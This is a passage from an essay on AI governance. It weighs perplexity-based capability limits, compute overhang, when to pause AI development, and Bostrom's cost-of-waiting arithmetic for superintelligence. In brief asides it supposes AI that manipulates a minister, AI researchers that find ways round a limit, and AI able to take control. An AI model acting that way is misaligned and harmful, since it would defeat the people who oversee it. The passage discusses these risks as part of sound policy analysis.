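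Perplexity also doesn't show which abilities a model has. As Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published its graph, nobody had predicted which skills would appear at which point on it. Nor does perplexity measure how a model compares with people, although OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may exceed them. A model can be better than anyone at guessing the next word in a report and worse than an ordinary employee at deciding what the report should cover. OpenAI tests its models on computer code, so its figures provide little direct evidence about whether a model could judge a climate policy or manipulate the minister responsible for it.

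Larsen and colleagues are also concerned about "overhang", meaning progress that builds up behind a limit. Researchers could keep finding better training methods while the limit stopped companies from using them on larger models. If the limit ended after two years, a company might make most of the delayed progress in a few months. A badly planned limit could therefore turn a gradual shift in power into a sudden one, which is more likely to lead to war in Goldstein's bargaining model.

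Raising the limit in small steps would reduce the danger. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on training algorithms, so that fewer unused improvements build up. Such research would be much harder to police than large training runs, which need huge data centres, because a researcher can write a new algorithm on a few pages or memorise it and take it to another company. Even without this restriction, they support a perplexity limit with an independent judge, because it would gain some time and could be the start of a better standard. They doubt the limit would last on its own, because reinforcement learning may already be enough to turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers. Those models could then find ways to build more capable AI despite the limit.

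### When to stop

Even with a good measure, someone has to choose when to apply the limit. Carlsmith suggests waiting for the sweet spot if people can hold back only to a limited extent. A year's pause in 2020 would have left researchers with models too weak to help them, while the same pause during the intermediate stage would give them AI that was better than they were at much of the work. The later pause would also leave them much closer to disaster if they misjudged the level, since the AI might be only slightly too weak to take control.

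He also sees a problem with this plan. Holding back once may make it easier to do again, because governments will have set up inspections and learned to cooperate. If companies race towards the most dangerous level while promising to slow down at the last moment, others have good reason to doubt them. Larsen and colleagues want a slowdown now, since they think alignment, security and society are not ready for AI that improves itself.

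Freezing AI at its late-2026 level would be early for anyone who hopes for help with wicked problems. Models could still prove theorems, forecast short-term events and help small groups find common ground. But they would not have reached Newman's intermediate stage, and a climate ministry could not expect them to outperform its best analysts. If developers wait until AI can do that, it may also have dangerous abilities. It would help to limit those abilities directly, for example by restricting how much an AI can do without permission, while letting its judgment improve. But nobody has shown that developers can keep better judgment separate from dangerous abilities for long.

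### The cost of waiting

A limit also delays the benefits of stronger AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today will die of ageing and disease if nothing changes, and superintelligence might find cures. From their point of view, even a high risk of catastrophe may be worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach a high level of capability quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use.

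Whether it is better to build superintelligence now or wait depends partly on how much waiting reduces the risk. Suppose a person would live another 40 years without superintelligence and 200 with it, but building it now has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Building it now gives this person an average of 0.8 × 200 = 160 years, four times what they would have if it were never built. Now suppose that waiting five years cuts the risk to 10 per cent, and that the person has a 5 per cent chance of dying in the meantime. The average rises to about 5 + (0.95 × 0.9 × 200) = 176 years, so waiting is better. If waiting cuts the risk only to 19 per cent, the average is about 159 years, and waiting is slightly worse.

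Someone who is seriously ill has more reason to oppose a delay. A patient with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving a five-year delay. Even if the delay halves the risk of catastrophe, waiting gives this patient about 110 years of life on average instead of 160. People who are not yet born have the opposite interest, since a catastrophe would prevent them from ever living, while a short delay would make little difference to most of them. Bostrom's analysis concentrates on people who already exist. Whose interests to count is a question of values that a better estimate of the risk would not settle, so the timing of superintelligence is also a wicked problem.

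One objection is that this question presents a false choice between superintelligence and no progress, when weaker AI would still be useful during a delay. It could help develop medicines and help people reason and coordinate better, which would make them less likely to take a badly judged gamble with stronger AI later. If new treatments cut the patient's yearly risk of death from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the patient's average remaining life under a five-year delay would rise from about 110 years to about 167, and waiting would become the better choice.

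The objection is weaker if only a much more capable AI could overcome the obstacles. This may be true of some diseases, though nobody can know in advance. Clinical trials take years, so even a treatment discovered at the start of a five-year delay might reach few patients before the delay ends. Weaker AI can also give more people dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons. If only a stronger AI could protect against that, waiting would add a risk that the example leaves out.

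We would probably lose less by stopping at weak superintelligence in climate change than in medicine. A cure found in five years is too late for a patient who would otherwise die this year. Much of the work on climate change is building things, agreeing on who pays, and waiting for old equipment to wear out, and a more intelligent AI would speed up only some of this. Countries could use the time to build what weaker AI had helped them design. The loss would be greater if strong superintelligence could invent something that removed most of the disagreement, such as a very cheap way to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Each year's delay would then mean another year of emissions. This would most hurt people who live where the heat and flooding are worst, and few of them have any say in when OpenAI or Anthropic trains its next model.
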